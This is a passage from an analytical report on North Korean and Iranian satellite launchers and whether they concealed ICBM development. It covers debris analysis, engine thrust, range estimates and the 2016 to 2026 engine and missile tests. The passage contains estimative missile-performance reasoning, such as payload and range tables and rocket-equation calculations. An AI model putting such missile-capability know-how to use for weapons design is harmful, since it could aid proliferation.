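The United States, Japan and South Korea tracked the launches with many sensors but released little of the data to protect their methods, as Wright (2012) explained in *Questions about North Korea's Unha-3 Failure*. Outside analysts had to work mostly from pictures, published impact points and wreckage.

Wright and Postol got their first real evidence from video of the 2009 launch. They calculated the rocket's thrust-to-weight ratio from how far it rose in its first 20 seconds. They assumed the first stage was 2.4 m wide, as analysts had long done for the Taepodong-2, and scaled the other stages from the pictures. They then used typical densities for propellant and structure to estimate a total weight of 80 to 85 tonnes, and calculated the thrust from that weight. They concluded that a cluster of four Nodong engines powered the first stage.

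They were wrong about the second stage. Because its size matched the Soviet SS-N-6, a submarine-launched missile with high-energy propellants, they concluded that North Korea had bought SS-N-6s from Russia. Better photographs in 2012 disproved this by showing that the Unha-3's tanks fitted the ratio for Nodong propellants, which need an oxidiser tank about 1.8 times the size of the fuel tank. SS-N-6 propellants need one only 1.2 times as large. Wright withdrew the claim in *Markus Schiller's Analysis of North Korea's Unha-3 Launcher* (Wright, 2013).

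South Korea's navy recovered several pieces of the first stage in December 2012. The largest was an oxidiser tank 7.6 m long and 2.4 m wide, which confirmed the width assumed in the 2009 calculation. Wright (2012) reports in *Debris from North Korea's Launcher* that traces inside the tank came from red fuming nitric acid, the oxidiser used in Scuds. The orange flame in the launch video suggested that the fuel was kerosene, as in Scuds, because a more energetic alternative burns with a transparent flame. The tank was made of a light aluminium-magnesium alloy instead of steel, with crude hand welds.

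The wreckage also showed, unexpectedly, that the Unha's first stage steered with four small engines. Scuds and Nodongs steer with vanes in the exhaust, which waste a little thrust. South Korean investigators credited each steering engine with 3 tonnes of thrust and each Nodong engine with 27, for a total of 120 tonnes. Wright (2013), in *South Korea's Analysis of North Korea's Rocket Debris*, thought the steering engines were probably less than half as strong, partly because feeding them would have taken about six extra tonnes of propellant, which the tanks could hardly hold. A month later he reported that the German rocket engineer Markus Schiller, who had shared his doubts, now considered 3 tonnes possible.

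A team of 52 experts, most of them South Korean, judged that North Korea had made most of the parts itself, according to Arms Control Wonk's *North Korea's Juche Rocket* (2013). Wright was less sure that it had made the engines. Their walls of soldered corrugated metal are hard to make, and Iraq had never mastered the technique, so it was odd to find them under such roughly welded tanks. The UN panel also examined the wreckage and later reported parts from the United States, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland and China, as well as parts from old Soviet Scuds, according to NK News's *Parts from U.S., UK and SK in North Korean rocket*. The British parts included pressure sensors that the manufacturer had sold in 2006 and 2010. Nearly all the imported parts were ordinary commercial goods that sanctions did not cover, so export controls on major rocket components could not have stopped North Korea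 from getting them.

The upper stages were harder to reconstruct because none of the recovered pieces came from them. Elleman thought the second stage was a modified Nodong missile with a wider body. Schiller and his colleague Robert Schmucker agreed about the propellants, but in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Unha-3* they argued that the stage had a much smaller, Scud-class engine. They relied on photographs of the stage being assembled and on flight data visible on screens in a North Korean control-room video. They acknowledged that the video was staged, since the clips on the wall were out of step and the media player's buttons were visible. Still, a computer model built on the data reproduced the published trajectory to within a few per cent.

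In that model, the second stage produces 14.5 tonnes of thrust for 200 seconds. With the third stage and a 700 kg warhead on top, it weighs about 17 tonnes at ignition, more than its thrust, so it relies on the speed it already has to keep climbing. The third stage burns a more energetic propellant but produces only 2.9 tonnes of thrust. These long, weak burns let a satellite launcher reach orbital height without coasting between stages, but Schiller and Schmucker estimate that they reduce a missile's range by more than 1,000 km compared with a Nodong engine in the second stage. North Korea had Nodong engines to spare, so its choice of engine was a poor one if it wanted to disguise a missile test.

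### What it could carry as a missile

Estimates of the Unha's performance as a missile varied widely. The earliest estimate below is from *An Analysis of North Korea's Unha-2 Launch Vehicle* (Wright, 2009), published two weeks before that rocket flew. The South Korean defence ministry's estimate, reported by Rappler, came out while investigators were studying the recovered oxidiser tank.

| Estimate | Warhead or other payload | Range | Basis |
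| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright, March 2009 | 500 kg | About 9,000 km | Technology of earlier North Korean missiles |
| Wright and Postol, June 2009 | 1,000 kg | 10,000–10,500 km | SS-N-6 as second stage, later withdrawn |
| South Korean defence ministry, December 2012 | 500–600 kg | Over 10,000 km | First-stage wreckage and simulation |
| Elleman, 2013 | Not stated | 5,000–6,000 km | First two stages only |
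| Schiller and Schmucker, 2013 | 700 kg | About 8,000 km | Scud-class engine in second stage |
| Schilling, 2015 | 800 kg | Washington, about 11,000 km | All three stages |
| Schilling, 2016 | Almost 1,000 kg | 10,000 km | All three stages |

Elleman's range estimate is about half of Schilling's, mainly because Elleman left out the third stage. He judged it too weak for a moderately heavy warhead and thought North Korea would need a stronger one to reach the continental United States. Schilling kept the weak stage and accepted the loss of efficiency. Elleman's estimate is a better guide to what a sensible designer would build from the Unha, but if North Korea were in a hurry, it might get a range closer to Schilling's.

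Schilling was also more optimistic than Schiller and Schmucker, though all three counted the same stages. With the German model's stage weights and thrusts, the rocket equation gives a rough total of 8.5 km/s added to a 700 kg warhead, before losses to gravity and air, and 8.1 km/s to a 1,000 kg one. If the losses stay the same, the heavier warhead flies only about 6,300 km. To send it 10,000 km, the rocket would have to be about 0.85 km/s faster. Warhead weight alone can't explain that gap, so Schilling must have assumed stronger or lighter stages. His articles give the results without the stage weights, so a reader can't check which. On the German model, a 550 kg warhead would fly about 9,300 km, fairly close to the South Korean figure.

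All these numbers apply only if the rocket could bear the load. Wright and Postol warned in 2009 that a frame built for a light satellite might not support a one-tonne warhead.

Accuracy was easier to estimate, because analysts can calculate a satellite's speed from its orbit. In 2016 the announced orbit ranged from 494.6 to 500 km in altitude, but American tracking put the satellite between 466 and 501 km. On average it was about 14 km too low, which corresponds to a speed about 8 m/s too slow. Schilling calculated that the same errors on a 10,000 km missile flight would have put the warhead almost 50 km short of its target and 10 km to the west. This was more accurate than in 2012, but the warhead would still have missed most cities.

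### Useful lessons from a poor weapon

Schilling had argued in September 2015, also for 38 North, that almost every technology North Korea needed to get from short-range Scuds to an ICBM came to it through the Unha. He named four:

- Clean separation of one stage and ignition of the next.
- Clusters of several engines, which North Korea needed because no single engine it had was strong enough to lift an ICBM.
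- Tanks and frames of light aluminium alloy, where earlier missiles had used heavy steel.
- High-energy propellants, which it first used successfully in the third stage.

Schilling's list slightly overstates the Unha's contribution, since the Taepodong-1 had already separated and lit an upper stage in 1998, but the other three examples are well supported.

In the same article he argued that the Unha-3 made a poor weapon because its upper stages were weak, it weighed about 90 tonnes, and it could fly only from fixed sites. He compared it to the R-7. He expected North Korea to prefer the KN-08, a smaller truck-mounted missile that it had shown in parades but never flown. The KN-08, he expected, would share little with the Unha beyond its third-stage engine.

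After the December 2012 launch, Susan Rice, the US ambassador to the UN, accused North Korea of firing "a multi-stage rocket using ballistic missile technology". James Clapper, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress in March 2013 that the launch had demonstrated long-range missile technology. The South Korean ministry went further and called the launch a missile test. The Korea Times (2012) reported the conclusion, based on the salvaged debris, that North Korea had tested ICBM technology.

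Not all of these statements conflict with Schilling's. Rice's phrase repeated the wording of resolution 1874, and it was accurate whether or not the satellite was a pretext. Clapper's statement was accurate too, since the rocket used technology that a long-range missile needs. The Pentagon itself had reported in 2012 that North Korea had not deployed the Taepodong-2 as a missile or shown that it could build a re-entry vehicle.

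The South Korean claim is weaker. Nitric acid can be stored at ordinary temperatures, which suits a weapon, but the Nodong engine needs it as its oxidiser. Finding it in the tank was therefore evidence of which engines North Korea had, rather than of what it wanted to launch.

The people involved are better evidence that the launcher and missile programmes were connected. The UN panel identified officials of the ruling party's Munitions Industry Department, which had a central role in the nuclear and missile programmes, beside Kim Jong Un during the December 2012 launch. Only Jon Pyong-Ho and Ju Kyu-Chang were reported to have accompanied Kim Jong Il at the 2009 launch. By 2013 Ju was the department's director and Jon a former director. The government gave 101 people the title of hero for the 2012 launch and named only one of them, Choe Chun-Sik, the head of the academy that develops the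 country's weapons. North Korea tested large engines at Sohae at least twice between April and September 2012, and the panel could not tell whether they were for the Unha, the KN-08 missile or something new. This overlap means missile engineers could learn from the satellite launches, but it does not prove that the satellites were a pretence.

North Korea's engineers learned more from some launches than from others. The Diplomat's *North Korea's Kwangmyongsong Satellite Launch* (2016) argued that every test gave North Korea knowledge that could hasten an ICBM. That was probably true of the flights up to 2012, when engineers were still making the rocket work. The 2016 flight used almost the same rocket as in 2012, so it mostly added confidence in the Unha, which was useful to missile makers only if they meant to deploy the Unha as a missile.

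### The two warning signs

In a 2015 article, Schilling named two developments that would change his mind about the space programme. The first was North Korea putting Unha-type missiles in hardened silos while satellite launches continued. Every successful launch would then make the missiles more reliable, and North Korea would be planning to keep them long enough to benefit. The second was a high-speed test of a re-entry vehicle during a satellite launch, perhaps one brought back from orbit with a scientific payload inside. North Korea had never shown a re-entry vehicle that could survive even half ICBM speed, and data from such a test would help any long-range missile it built.

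After the February 2016 launch, he added signs that would be visible earlier. Crews might be practising for war if they repeatedly set up rockets on the pad and took them down. They had already cut the final, most visible preparations from weeks to days, but a weapon would need them cut to hours. He also expected a militarised Unha to fly at least once more to improve its accuracy.

None of these signs had appeared by early 2016. They were good tests of whether North Korea meant to use the Unha as a missile, but not of how close it was to an ICBM by another route. Schilling expected a real ICBM to come from that other route, with the mobile missile entering service sometime after 2020. The ICBMs that North Korea flew in 2017 were indeed new mobile missiles with a different main engine, and the first flew only 17 months after the last Unha.

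## Late 2016 to 2026: North Korean missile work announced as satellite work

North Korea first presented the engine behind its first ICBMs as satellite hardware. On 20 September 2016, seven months after the last Unha flight, the state news agency KCNA reported that Kim Jong Un had watched a static test of the engine, fired while fixed to a stand on the ground, at the Sohae launch site. In 2022 the government went further and described two flights of ICBM hardware as camera tests. These two episodes are closer to literal cover than anything in the Unha's history.

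### The engine tests of 2016 and 2017

According to KCNA's *Kim Jong Un Guides Ground Jet Test of New-type High-Power Engine*, the single engine produced 80 tonnes of thrust and ran for 200 seconds. KCNA said it would power a launcher for geostationary satellites, which orbit about 35,800 km above the equator and so stay over one point on the ground. KCNA credited the National Aerospace Development Administration, the country's space agency. Kim wanted North Korea to have geostationary satellites within a couple of years.

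According to Spaceflight101's *North Korean Rocket Engine Test*, each of the Unha-3's four main engines produced about 30 tonnes of thrust. One of the new engines would therefore produce two-thirds as much thrust as all four together. That would help a launcher, and help a missile even more, because a rocket with one strong engine can be smaller and simpler than one with four weak ones.

A ground test gives outsiders very little evidence of an engine's purpose, because there is no flight path or upper stage to examine. The best evidence was the propellant. John Schilling, quoted in Aerospace Testing International (2016), judged from the colour of the flame that the engine burned the same high-energy storable propellants as the Musudan, a North Korean intermediate-range missile. Storable propellants suit a weapon, but they don't prove that the engine was meant for one, since Russia and China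 have both launched geostationary satellites on rockets whose first stages burned them.

Other evidence suggested the engine was meant for missiles. In early 2016, months before KCNA linked an engine of this size to satellites, the US Treasury had sanctioned Iranian missile officials for working with North Korea on an 80-ton booster. Chae, a specialist at South Korea's space agency, told the German broadcaster DW (*North Korea tests satellite-launch engine*) that the engine was probably bringing North Korea close to an ICBM that could hit the American mainland.

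In April 2016, KCNA had announced an earlier engine test as work on ICBMs with more powerful nuclear warheads, according to DW's *North Korea claims new rocket engine test* (2016), so the satellite label in September can't have been meant to conceal North Korea's wish for such a missile. The label may have given friendly governments an argument against new sanctions, or the engineers may have planned to use the engine for both purposes, but no public record shows which.

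Kim watched another engine test at Sohae in March 2017 and called it "a new birth" of the rocket industry. KCNA again mentioned satellites, but DW's *North Korea tests new rocket engine* (2017) describes it as a test of a long-range missile engine. Four small steering engines surrounded the main nozzle. Schilling had seen none in the September test and thought that the whole engine might swivel instead. Outside analysts generally treat the March engine as the September design with steering engines added. They base this on photographs, and North Korea's figure of 80 tonnes of thrust is hard to reconcile with the small missile that flew next.

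Analysts also disagree about where the design came from. Schilling thought in 2016 that it mixed several technologies and did not copy any Russian engine. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment later described the engine that made the ICBMs possible as based on an old and reliable Soviet design.

### The missiles of 2017

The Hwasong-12, a single-stage intermediate-range missile, flew successfully on 14 May 2017, eight weeks after the March test. It appeared to use the same engine. The Hwasong-14, which added a second stage, flew twice in July. The larger Hwasong-15, whose engine had two combustion chambers, followed in November.

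| Date (local) | Missile | Greatest height (km) | Distance flown (km) | Burnout speed (km/s) | Range at that speed (km) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 May 2017 | Hwasong-12 | 2,110 | 790 | 5.6 | 4,400 |
| 4 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | 2,800 | 930 | 6.2 | 5,900 |
| 28 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 | 3,720 | 1,000 | 6.8 | 8,000 |
| 29 November 2017 | Hwasong-15 | 4,475 | 950 | 7.2 | 10,000 |
| 27 February 2022 | Announced as a satellite test | 620 | 300 | 3.4 | 1,300 |
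| 5 March 2022 | Announced as a satellite test | 560 | 270 | 3.2 | 1,100 |
| 24 March 2022 | Hwasong-17 or Hwasong-15 | 6,200 | 1,080 | 7.9 | 17,000 |

Governments in the region reported the heights and distances. The last two columns come from the same simplified orbit equations as the earlier table of burnout speeds. They probably understate what the steeply fired missiles could do on a flatter path, where the missiles would lose less speed to gravity.

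None of these missiles was a converted Unha. The 2017 missiles travelled on trucks, and each had one main engine that burned a more energetic propellant than the Unha's cluster of Nodong engines. *Two Unusual Missile Launches Hint at a New Security Crisis* (Panda, 2022) noted that North Korea had never used this engine, the technology that mattered most to its ICBMs, in a space launch. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Iran's Space Launch* likewise concluded that the 80-ton engine appeared to have gone to the ICBM programme, since it was not on North Korea's latest launcher.

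The four lessons that Schilling had credited to the Unha can also be checked against the missiles of 2017. Stage separation probably did carry over, since the Hwasong-14 had two stages and worked on its first flight. No missile that flew that year needed clustered engines. The Musudan's main engine also burned high-energy propellants, so missile engineers had another source of experience with them. Light alloy tanks may have helped, but no public evidence shows how much. The Unha may have saved the missile engineers some time, but it didn't supply the engine they lacked.

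Officials who feared a North Korean ICBM between 2009 and 2016 were therefore right that the country would build one, but wrong about which rocket it would be. American, Japanese and South Korean reports often described the Taepodong-2 as an ICBM even after the Hwasongs had flown, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute complained. The institute thought the Unha had probably once served as a test platform for ICBM parts, but had long since stopped doing so.

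### The two flights of early 2022

In April 2018 North Korea announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests. Kim renounced the pledge in December 2019, and in January 2022 his government said it was considering resuming the tests. At that point it had not flown an ICBM since the Hwasong-15.

North Korea launched rockets on 27 February and 5 March 2022. State media reported that the space agency and the Academy of Defence Science, which develops the country's missiles, had tested parts for a reconnaissance satellite. These included cameras, a system for sending images, and attitude control, which uses small thrusters to turn a craft in flight. Yang writes in *Ministry of National Defense*, a summary for the South Korean newspaper Asia Economy, that the reports did not use the word "missile" or show pictures of the rockets.

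At first outsiders had no reason to suspect an ICBM. The flights rose only 560 to 620 km, and analysts at 38 North thought North Korea had used medium-range missiles. The speed was consistent with that, since a rocket that rises 620 km and lands 300 km away has a burnout speed of about 3.4 km/s, less than half that of the Hwasong-15 in 2017.

On 10 March the Pentagon (2022) announced that both flights had involved a new ICBM, first seen at a parade in October 2020. It thought North Korea was probably evaluating the missile before a full-range test, "potentially disguised as a space launch". The only new ICBM at that parade was the Hwasong-17, a truck-mounted missile with twice as many main engines as the Hwasong-15.

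South Korea published the same conclusion at the same time. In a message to reporters, which Yang quotes in *North Korea's Recent Two Missiles Are Tests of New ICBM*, its defence ministry attributed the finding to precise analysis by both countries. An American official said that Washington had also worked closely with Japan. Neither government said which sensors had identified the rocket or released their measurements, so the public had to take the identification on trust.

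Analysts could still explain how an ICBM might fly such a short path. Analysts in Cyprus Mail's *US says North Korea tested ICBM system as leader expands space effort* (2022) suggested that only one stage had flown, perhaps with less fuel. 38 North's *Burying the Lede* (2022) added that engineers can easily shut down a liquid-fuel engine early. The Hwasong-17's first stage needed two twin-chamber engines to fire together, so a cautious team might well have wanted to test it at low speed first.

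The satellite story was probably at least partly true. State media reported that Kim had looked at high-resolution pictures of the ground from the tests, and a rocket can carry a camera while engineers test its engines. Panda told reporters that North Korea was developing technologies with uses in both ICBMs and satellites. North Korea deceived by omission, keeping the rocket itself secret for 11 days.

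Attitude control may have been the most useful part for a missile. An ICBM with several warheads usually carries them on a small vehicle that separates from the last stage, turns with thrusters, and releases each warhead toward a different target. A satellite uses similar thrusters to point its camera. Panda thought that tests of satellite parts could help North Korea develop missiles with multiple warheads, which Kim had said in January 2021 he wanted. The older worry about satellite launches was that a booster might carry a warhead. By 2022 North Korea already had boosters that could, and it stood to learn more from the payload than from the booster.

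### Why Washington and Seoul published

The Pentagon said it was revealing the finding so that other governments would unite against North Korea's missile programme. An unnamed American official told reporters that the United States had also wanted to reduce strategic risk. The Treasury planned new sanctions for the following day, and the official promised more measures.

Analysts at 38 North thought a further aim was to undermine any later attempt to present an ICBM test as a space launch. They compared the disclosure with the release of intelligence about Russian plans to stage false incidents in Ukraine. Jordan News made the same comparison and reported that officials were trying to prevent a fuller test. Panda suspected that the American government also wanted to avoid looking surprised when that test came.

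The official added that North Korea had "historically used its space launches to try to hide" progress on ICBMs. The history only partly supports this claim, because no Unha became a deployed missile and the missile work that North Korea announced as satellite work in late 2016 was a ground test, not a launch.

North Korea launched another missile on 16 March 2022, but it failed soon after lift-off. A South Korean lawmaker who had attended a military briefing said debris fell on Pyongyang. On 24 March a missile climbed above 6,200 km and landed 1,080 km from its launch site (Open Nuclear Network, *24 March 2022 DPRK ICBM Test*, 2022). The table lists its speed as 7.9 km/s, which is enough to reach any part of the United States.

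This time North Korea announced an ICBM, which it called the Hwasong-17. Yang's *Why North Korea Fired a Fake ICBM Hwasong-17* reports that the South Korean defence ministry told parliament the missile was really the older Hwasong-15. The lawmaker Ha Tae-keung said the motive was fear of how North Koreans would react to the failure eight days earlier (Lincoln Daily News, *S.Korea says N.Korea staged 'largest ICBM' fakery to recover from failed test*, 2022). A lighter payload might explain why the Hwasong-15 flew higher than it had in 2017. If Seoul was right, North Korea had, within a month, presented work on a new ICBM as satellite work and then passed off an old ICBM as the new one.

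Outsiders were still unsure about that flight a year later. 38 North's *March 16 HS-17 ICBM Launch Highlights Deployment and Political Messages* (2023) described the Hwasong-17's March 2023 launch as the missile's "second or third" success. By then North Korea was presenting the missile as deployed.

North Korea never carried out the predicted full-range test under a satellite label. In March 2022, the 38 North analysts had listed four possible courses, from a steep ICBM test with a space cover story to open ICBM tests alongside a separate satellite launcher. North Korea took the last course, which the analysts had expected to bring the most foreign protest. The disclosure may have helped rule out the disguise, but North Korea also had less to fear from testing openly. In May 2022, China and Russia vetoed an American proposal for new UN sanctions.

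### Chollima-1 and its military satellites

North Korea's next satellite launcher, the Chollima-1, first flew in May 2023. Analysts who studied pictures of it thought its first stage used the same engine as the Hwasong-15, an ICBM that had flown more than five years earlier. If they were right, the missile came before the launcher, as with the Soviet Union's R-7, and the Chollima-1 could not have been cover for developing the engine.

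| Date (local) | Rocket | Satellite | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 May 2023 | Chollima-1 | Malligyong-1 | Second stage failed to ignite |
| 24 August 2023 | Chollima-1 | Malligyong-1 | Failed in third-stage flight, by North Korea's account |
| 21 November 2023 | Chollima-1 | Malligyong-1 | Satellite in orbit |
| 27 May 2024 | New launcher with liquid oxygen and kerosene | Malligyong-1-1 | First stage exploded |

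Independent analysts had a new way to follow the November 2023 flight, using GPS signals. Rocket exhaust disturbs the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, which alters GPS signals passing through it. In the podcast *North Korea's New Satellite* (Lewis and Stein, 2023), the arms control specialist Jeffrey Lewis said that data from ground stations in Japan showed a disturbance in a different place from those of the two failed launches. He concluded that the second stage had burned this time but not in the earlier launches. North Korea had said that the second stage also worked in August, so either its account or his reading of the earlier data was incomplete. Lewis thought the satellite had probably reached orbit, but that the data were not enough to prove it independently.

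The engine that North Korea announced in 2016 as satellite hardware did eventually help launch a satellite, if analysts have traced its lineage correctly. This does not show that the announcement was honest. North Korea flew the engine on missiles for six years before using it on a launcher, and has still not launched a geostationary satellite.

The stated purpose of the satellites had changed too. Kim said in March 2022 that reconnaissance satellites would give his armed forces real-time information about American, South Korean and Japanese forces. North Korea's space law had once opposed the militarisation of space, but that year the legislature revised it to allow defence uses. A satellite label therefore no longer implied a civilian purpose. The change also weakened the usual argument that satellite launches are cover for missile development, because a government that wants spy satellites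 has a strong military reason to build a launcher even if it never learns anything useful for missiles.

### A launcher that makes a worse missile

Unlike the Chollima-1, the rocket that exploded in May 2024 burned deep-cooled liquid oxygen and kerosene. The R-7 used the same combination, which is awkward for a weapon. This was the first North Korean launcher whose main engine a missile builder would have had little reason to want.

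By then North Korea's missile engineers were moving to solid fuel. In December 2022 they tested a large solid-fuel motor at Sohae, and the government announced it as work on a new strategic weapon. The Hwasong-18, the country's first solid-fuel ICBM, flew in April 2023, a month before the first launch of the liquid-fuelled Chollima-1. The two programmes seem to have used different technologies because they had different requirements, as an analyst would expect of a real space programme beside a mature missile programme.

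The change of propellant also strengthened suspicions of Russian help. Kim met Vladimir Putin at a Russian spaceport in September 2023, and Putin indicated that Russia would help North Korea with satellites. The successful launch came two months later, which was too little time to design a rocket or a satellite, though Russian engineers could have reviewed the data from the two failures. The case for Russian help is stronger for the 2024 rocket, because Russia has decades of experience with liquid oxygen and kerosene, and North Korea changed propellants within six months of a success. The evidence is still circumstantial. North Korea may have been working on the engine for years, and the 2024 rocket exploded during its first stage, which makes expert help harder to infer.

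### Sohae in 2026

North Korea had made no further satellite launch by July 2026, when Herald Business reported new work at Sohae. Commercial satellite pictures examined by NK News showed that workers had repaved the coastal launch pad between 15 and 18 July and had been digging through a nearby forest since mid-June, apparently to lay power or safety lines. Workers last repaired the pad this way in June and July 2023, between the first two Chollima-1 launches, so the repaving could indicate preparations for another flight. The ruling party's congress in February had promised better reconnaissance satellites and weapons to attack enemy satellites in wartime.

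Missile tests were more frequent. The Korea Times' *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (2026) counted 16 ballistic missile launches by 12 October, compared with six in all of 2025, though none was an ICBM. Yang Uk of the Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, told the newspaper that North Korea was still "nowhere near" being able to strike the American mainland consistently. Nine years after Kim's government declared its nuclear force complete, the doubt about its long-range missiles was whether they were reliable, and satellite launches had done little to resolve it.

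In November 2026 satellite pictures of Sohae showed signs of another engine test. *트럼프 '김정은 러브콜' 당시 북한은 탄도미사일 엔진 시험 실시*, a report by the South Korean broadcaster SBS on NK News's findings, said that plants near a test stand had withered between 15 and 19 November, as they had after earlier firings. On 15 November the stand's movable cover was open and large vehicles were beside it. North Korea built the stand in 2022 and had used it for at least five solid-fuel motor tests for ICBMs or intermediate-range missiles. The NK News analysts thought the signs strongly suggested a test, but they could not rule out deliberate deception and had no sharp pictures from the days between 15 and 19 November.

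North Korea did not announce the test, which took place around the time Donald Trump was visiting China and seeking a meeting with Kim. Zwirko (2026), in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*, suggested that Kim's government might have timed it to look like a rejection. NK News also raised the possibility that the government had kept quiet to avoid embarrassing Trump. Both explanations could be true if the message was meant for American officials, who have their own satellites, and not for the public. But the engineers may just have been ready to test that week, and pictures of scorched plants can't show whether the timing was a diplomatic signal.

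## 2005 to 2019: Iran's Safir and Simorgh launchers

Iran built its first two satellite launchers around the engine of the Nodong, a North Korean missile it had acquired in the 1990s and renamed the Shahab-3. Forden (2010), a missile analyst at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought Iran had bought a production line for the engines and mastered the technology by making and modifying them for years.

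Iran's first satellite, Sina-1, went up on a Russian rocket in October 2005. *Iran's Ballistic Missile and Space Launch Programs* (Hildreth 2012), a US Congressional Research Service (CRS) study, reports that a second satellite, Mesbah, which Iran developed with Italy, was still in Italy in 2012 because of sanctions. This dependence on other countries gave Iran an ordinary reason to want its own launcher. But Iran had also hidden parts of its nuclear programme from inspectors, so its rivals had reason to suspect any large rocket it flew.

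### Safir

Safir's first stage was a lengthened Shahab-3. According to Iran's space agency, the rocket was 22 m long and 1.25 m wide and weighed 26 tonnes. On 2 February 2009 it put the 27 kg satellite Omid into orbit. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2009) calculated that Safir had to add 7.58 km/s to Omid's speed while lifting it to 240 km. The Earth's rotation added another 0.21 km/s. North Korea gains more by launching due east, but Iran launches toward the south-east to avoid its neighbours.

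Outside analysts argued about whether a rocket as small as the Safir could reach orbit with only two stages, as Iran claimed. Arms Control Wonk (2009) pointed out that a two-stage launcher would be a significant advance on Scud technology, and David Wright calculated that one with more energetic storable propellants could reach orbit. Forden said in Ploughshares' *Evidence is mounting that Iran used beefed-up rockets* that a three-stage Safir could never have carried a nuclear warhead far, but that a two-stage one with better fuel could carry it farther. Wright thought that even the better rocket could not carry one to the United States.

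Safir had two stages, as Iran had said. The upper stage used a pair of small steering engines of a type found on the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine-launched missile. Their energetic propellant suited them to an upper stage, but they produced little thrust. Safir's satellites all weighed 50 kg or less and orbited so low that air drag brought them down within weeks or months.

### Simorgh and its likeness to Unha

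Iran displayed a mock-up of a larger launcher, Simorgh, in February 2010. Officials said it would fly that year, but it first flew in 2016. According to *Simorgh*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rocket is 27 m long, weighs 70 to 87 tonnes and was meant to put 250 kg into a 500 km orbit. Four Shahab-3 engines power the first stage. If they match the Nodong engines that South Korean investigators studied in the Unha wreckage, they produce about 108 tonnes of thrust in total. The second stage has four of the small steering engines. CSIS and the Pentagon's analysts describe a two-stage rocket, while Elleman counts a third stage, a solid-fuel motor that weighs less than a tonne.

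| Date | Rocket | Satellite | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 August 2008 | Safir | None known | Failed |
| 2 February 2009 | Safir | Omid | In orbit until 25 April |
| 15 June 2011 | Safir | Rasad-1 | In orbit |
| 3 February 2012 | Safir | Navid | In orbit for about two months |
| 2 February 2015 | Safir | Fajr | In orbit |
| 19 April 2016 | Simorgh | None known | Suborbital test or failure |
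| 27 July 2017 | Simorgh | None known | Iran announced a success; nothing reached orbit |
| 15 January 2019 | Simorgh | Payam | Third stage failed, by Elleman's account |

The table leaves out several Safir failures. In an article for SpaceNews, Uzi Rubin, the first director of Israel's missile defence organisation, counted at least three after the 2012 success. Another Safir exploded on its pad in 2019.

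Simorgh resembles the Unha most in its first stage, because both rockets use four engines of the same family. Lewis compared models of the two in 2016 and found that Simorgh's first stage was one or two metres longer and its engines were arranged differently. The ratio of its tanks also differed, which led him to suggest that Simorgh might use liquid oxygen, though he wanted more evidence. That would have made it a poor basis for a missile, but Elleman later described the main engines as Nodongs, which use nitric acid.

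Technology seems to have moved in both directions between Iran and North Korea. CSIS cites American press reports that North Korea shipped large engines to Iran during the nuclear talks and supplied design data for Simorgh. Lewis noticed that the third stage of the Unha that reached orbit in 2012 resembled a stage first seen on Safir. Forden thought Iran had probably learned to cluster engines largely on its own, and the different engine layout supports that view.

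Rubin was struck by how differently Iran and North Korea used their shared parts. Iran moved from a small launcher to a large one, testing as it went, while North Korea gave up its small rocket after one flight and built a 90-tonne one. He suspected that North Korea was in a hurry because it needed the first stage for an ICBM. He was wrong about the reason, since its 2017 ICBMs used a different engine, but the contrast still suggests that Iran felt less urgency.

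### The accusation

In January 2019 Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, warned Iran not to launch Simorgh, saying its technology was "virtually identical" to that of ballistic missiles (Quartz, *Iran's satellite launcher isn't "virtually identical" to a ballistic missile*, 2019). After another failed launch in February 2020, he also called the technologies "interchangeable" and said the launches gave Iran missile experience "under the guise of a peaceful space program" (RFE/RL, *Is Iran Using Space Launches To Develop Long-Range Missiles?*, 2020).

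The case for suspicion was stronger than these phrases suggest. One company, the Shahid Hemmat Industrial Group (SHIG), made both Simorgh and Iran's liquid-fuel missiles. On 17 January 2016, the day after the nuclear deal with Iran took effect, the United States sanctioned SHIG's director and two defence ministry officials. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Those Involved in Ballistic Missile Procurement for Iran* said SHIG technicians had travelled to North Korea in the past several years to work on an 80-ton rocket booster. It called two of the sanctioned men "critical" to the booster's development and said both had gone to Pyongyang during contract negotiations. SHIG had also arranged shipments from North Korea of valves, electronics and measuring equipment suitable for ground tests of missiles or launchers.

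There was also evidence of nuclear intent. In 2004 American intelligence obtained a laptop containing Iranian engineers' drawings of a Shahab-3 re-entry vehicle redesigned around what looked like a nuclear device. Iran said it would limit its missiles to a range of 2,000 km, but a satellite launcher let the same engineers cluster engines and fly a heavy multi-stage rocket without openly abandoning that limit.

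American intelligence agencies made the accusation more cautiously than Pompeo did. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iran Military Power* (2019) said that Simorgh "could serve as a test bed" for ICBM technologies and might reach ICBM range if configured as a missile. The Air Force's National Air and Space Intelligence Center (2020) wrote that progress in space "could shorten a pathway to an ICBM". Neither called the satellites a pretence. Brookes and Venable (2021), in the Heritage Foundation commentary *What Iran’s Failed Satellite Launch Likely Signals*, thought it "highly likely" that the programme was cover, partly because space was an expensive and arguably frivolous pursuit for a poor economy. But poor governments also spend money on prestige, and Rubin, who distrusted both Iran's and North Korea's programmes, thought they existed first of all to glorify the regimes.

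The 80-ton engine was the most serious evidence that Iran wanted the means to build an ICBM, but it weakens the claim that Iran was using its satellite launchers to develop one. North Korea apparently used the engine in its ICBMs, and no Iranian launcher had used it by 2019. If Iran had wanted its space programme to hide missile work, it could have announced the engine as one for satellite launchers, as North Korea did eight months after the sanctions.

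### The reply

Elleman's general objections to treating a launcher as a missile apply with some force to Simorgh, because its second stage has low thrust for the weight it must push. The German model of the Unha gave its third stage, which resembles Safir's upper stage, 2.9 tonnes of thrust. Simorgh's second stage has twice as many engines as Safir's, so it probably produces about 6 tonnes. If the first stage weighs 75 tonnes and the whole rocket 87, those engines have to push about 12 tonnes. By this rough estimate, they would take around seven minutes to burn nine tonnes of propellant, while one Nodong engine would take less than a minute and a half. On a missile's climbing path, the longer burn would increase gravity losses by about 1 km/s, though the stage would recover part of that as height.

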